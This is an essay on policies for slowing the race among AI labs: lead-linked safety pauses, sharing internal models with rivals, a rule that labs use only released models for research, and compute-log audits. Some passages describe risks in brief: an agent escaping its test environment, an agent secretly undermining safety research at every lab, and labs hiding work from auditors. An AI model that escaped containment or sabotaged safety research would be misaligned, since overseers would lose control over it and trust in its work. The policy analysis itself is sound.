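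Slowing the American frontier should also slow Chinese developers somewhat, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). This is another reason a leader could slow down without giving up its whole lead.

In his response to Amodei's November essay, Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI R&D as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

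Anthropic has shown that it will spend some time on safety, but it has not tied the amount to the size of its lead. It could promise, for example, that whenever it is more than three months ahead of its nearest rival, it will spend half of the extra time on alignment before training a stronger model. Evaluators with access to several labs could measure the lead without telling the labs about each other's methods. Such a promise would give rivals less reason to fear a restriction, since they would know that the leader would use part of any advantage to wait.

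### Sharing internal models with rivals

A proposal called internal model transparency would require a lab that puts a model into internal use to offer the same model to researchers at other labs. This would take away the leader's private advantage, and rivals would know how good its best model was because they would be using it. The proposal goes much further than disclosure laws, which at most require labs to disclose that a model exists and what risks it poses.

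The proposal is supposed to slow the race by making research automation less profitable. Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best data for training a scientific model. At present, Anthropic can use its coding model to catch up in science. If DeepMind could use the same coding model, it could combine that model with its own data and stay ahead. Each lab would then have a reason to let others pay to develop the best research assistant, and to spend its own money on something it doesn't have to share.

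At first, though, sharing would help followers and might leave the frontier moving just as fast. Suppose access to the leader's unreleased model raises followers' speed to 1.7 in the simple model. The lead after a year falls to 0.5, but the frontier still moves 1.9. The frontier slows only if the leader responds by investing less in research automation, and it might not. Coding models earn a great deal from ordinary customers, so labs would keep improving them even if rivals could use them. Having more companies near the frontier would also make it harder to reach a later agreement to slow down.

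Regulators could probably check whether rivals were getting the right model. An auditor could compare hashes of the weights that staff and rivals use, or send the same difficult tasks to both models. Price and volume would cause more disputes. A lab could formally comply while charging rivals ten times its costs, or while letting them run only a few agents when its own staff run thousands. Somebody would have to set fair terms, and the US Supreme Court has said that judges are poorly placed to do so. The law would also have to define which companies qualify as rivals and how many employees can use a model before that counts as internal use.

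Under the rule, a flawed model would spread to other labs as soon as its maker started using it, although the maker would not have to release an unsafe model to the public. An agent that might escape from its test environment would be running at several companies instead of one. If it secretly undermined research, it could corrupt the safety work of every leading lab at once. But more safety teams could look for such faults. Unreleased OpenAI models were involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and researchers at another lab might have noticed the danger earlier. Giving rivals' safety teams a short period to test the model before anyone used it for research would keep much of this benefit and reduce the risk.

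The rule could begin in the United States alone, since the closest race is between American labs. Chinese developers could then automate research without sharing anything, and each additional lab with access would give spies another place to steal from. An agreement with China could cover both countries' labs. It would be fairly easy to confirm that a Chinese lab was serving a particular model to American researchers, but much harder to confirm that the lab had no better model.

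### Using only released models for research

Brinton would instead let labs choose when to release a model but forbid them to use it for their own R&D until they had released it. This would end the insiders' head start in models without requiring a lab to help a rival before it was ready to sell the model to everyone. Brinton argues that the lag between internal and public models makes AI progress harder to see and needlessly intensifies the race. He considers the rule clear and not too burdensome for labs, but doesn't think it would slow AI development enough on its own.

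The rule would probably set a lab back by about two months of model progress at Anthropic's recent pace. The setback would vary with events outside the lab's control. Brinton's average gap rises to 5.4 points when he allows for the period when Fable was offline.

Enforcing the rule would require records of what each model does inside a company. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a suitable system, although it was designed mainly to limit the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research. A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how many chip-hours it used and which finished model it ran, if any. An outside auditor would check the log. For Brinton's rule, the auditor would look for research jobs that used a model not on the public list.

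Dean and Larsen warn that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating. A lab could run forbidden work on chips outside the system or mislabel capabilities research as something else. They think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. The rule would also need exceptions, because a lab can't finish a model without running it. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts at tasks, and safety tests require the model to work as an agent.

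The definition of a released model matters even more. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, Anthropic might have argued that releasing Fable counted as releasing both. Its staff could then have kept using Mythos for research while customers got refusals. This is the best-known case of unequal access, and to cover it, the rule would have to require the same safeguards for staff doing AI R&D as for customers, or require that customers get the same help as staff.

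Brinton's rule would also give labs a new reason to release models too early. Under the rule, each week that Anthropic held back new models in November to improve its misuse classifiers would also have kept those models out of its research. A careful company would accept that loss, but a careless one might decide that its classifiers were good enough. Requiring an independent test before release would help, but the tester would come under the same pressure.

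Release is an imperfect test of whether a model is safe for research. A model may be too dangerous to sell because it can help a stranger make a biological weapon, yet safe for a few supervised engineers to use. Another may behave well with customers but be dangerous once it can change the training code for its successor. A fixed waiting period would not reward early release, because the wait would be the same whether or not the company sold the model.

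elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, analyse waiting periods of this kind. With a lag of three months, for instance, a lab could use only models at least three months old for AI R&D, or models no more capable than those it had trained by then. A freeze would instead set a level of ability above which no model could do such work. They compare both with a cap on the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research, and tentatively rate the cap as similar or slightly better. They would ideally combine them, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag or freeze has more effect in the long run.

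Brinton says his rule would still let the United States keep its lead over China, which is plausible for a while. If labs kept to their release schedules, the rule would act roughly like a 60-day wait, which Lifland expects to delay full automation of AI R&D by about two months. On December 3, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best public American one. But the margin is thin, and a Chinese lab may have a better unreleased model. If the rule also led American labs to release their models sooner, Chinese developers could start distilling them sooner. American regulators couldn't make a foreign lab do its research with released models unless an international agreement gave inspectors access to its logs.
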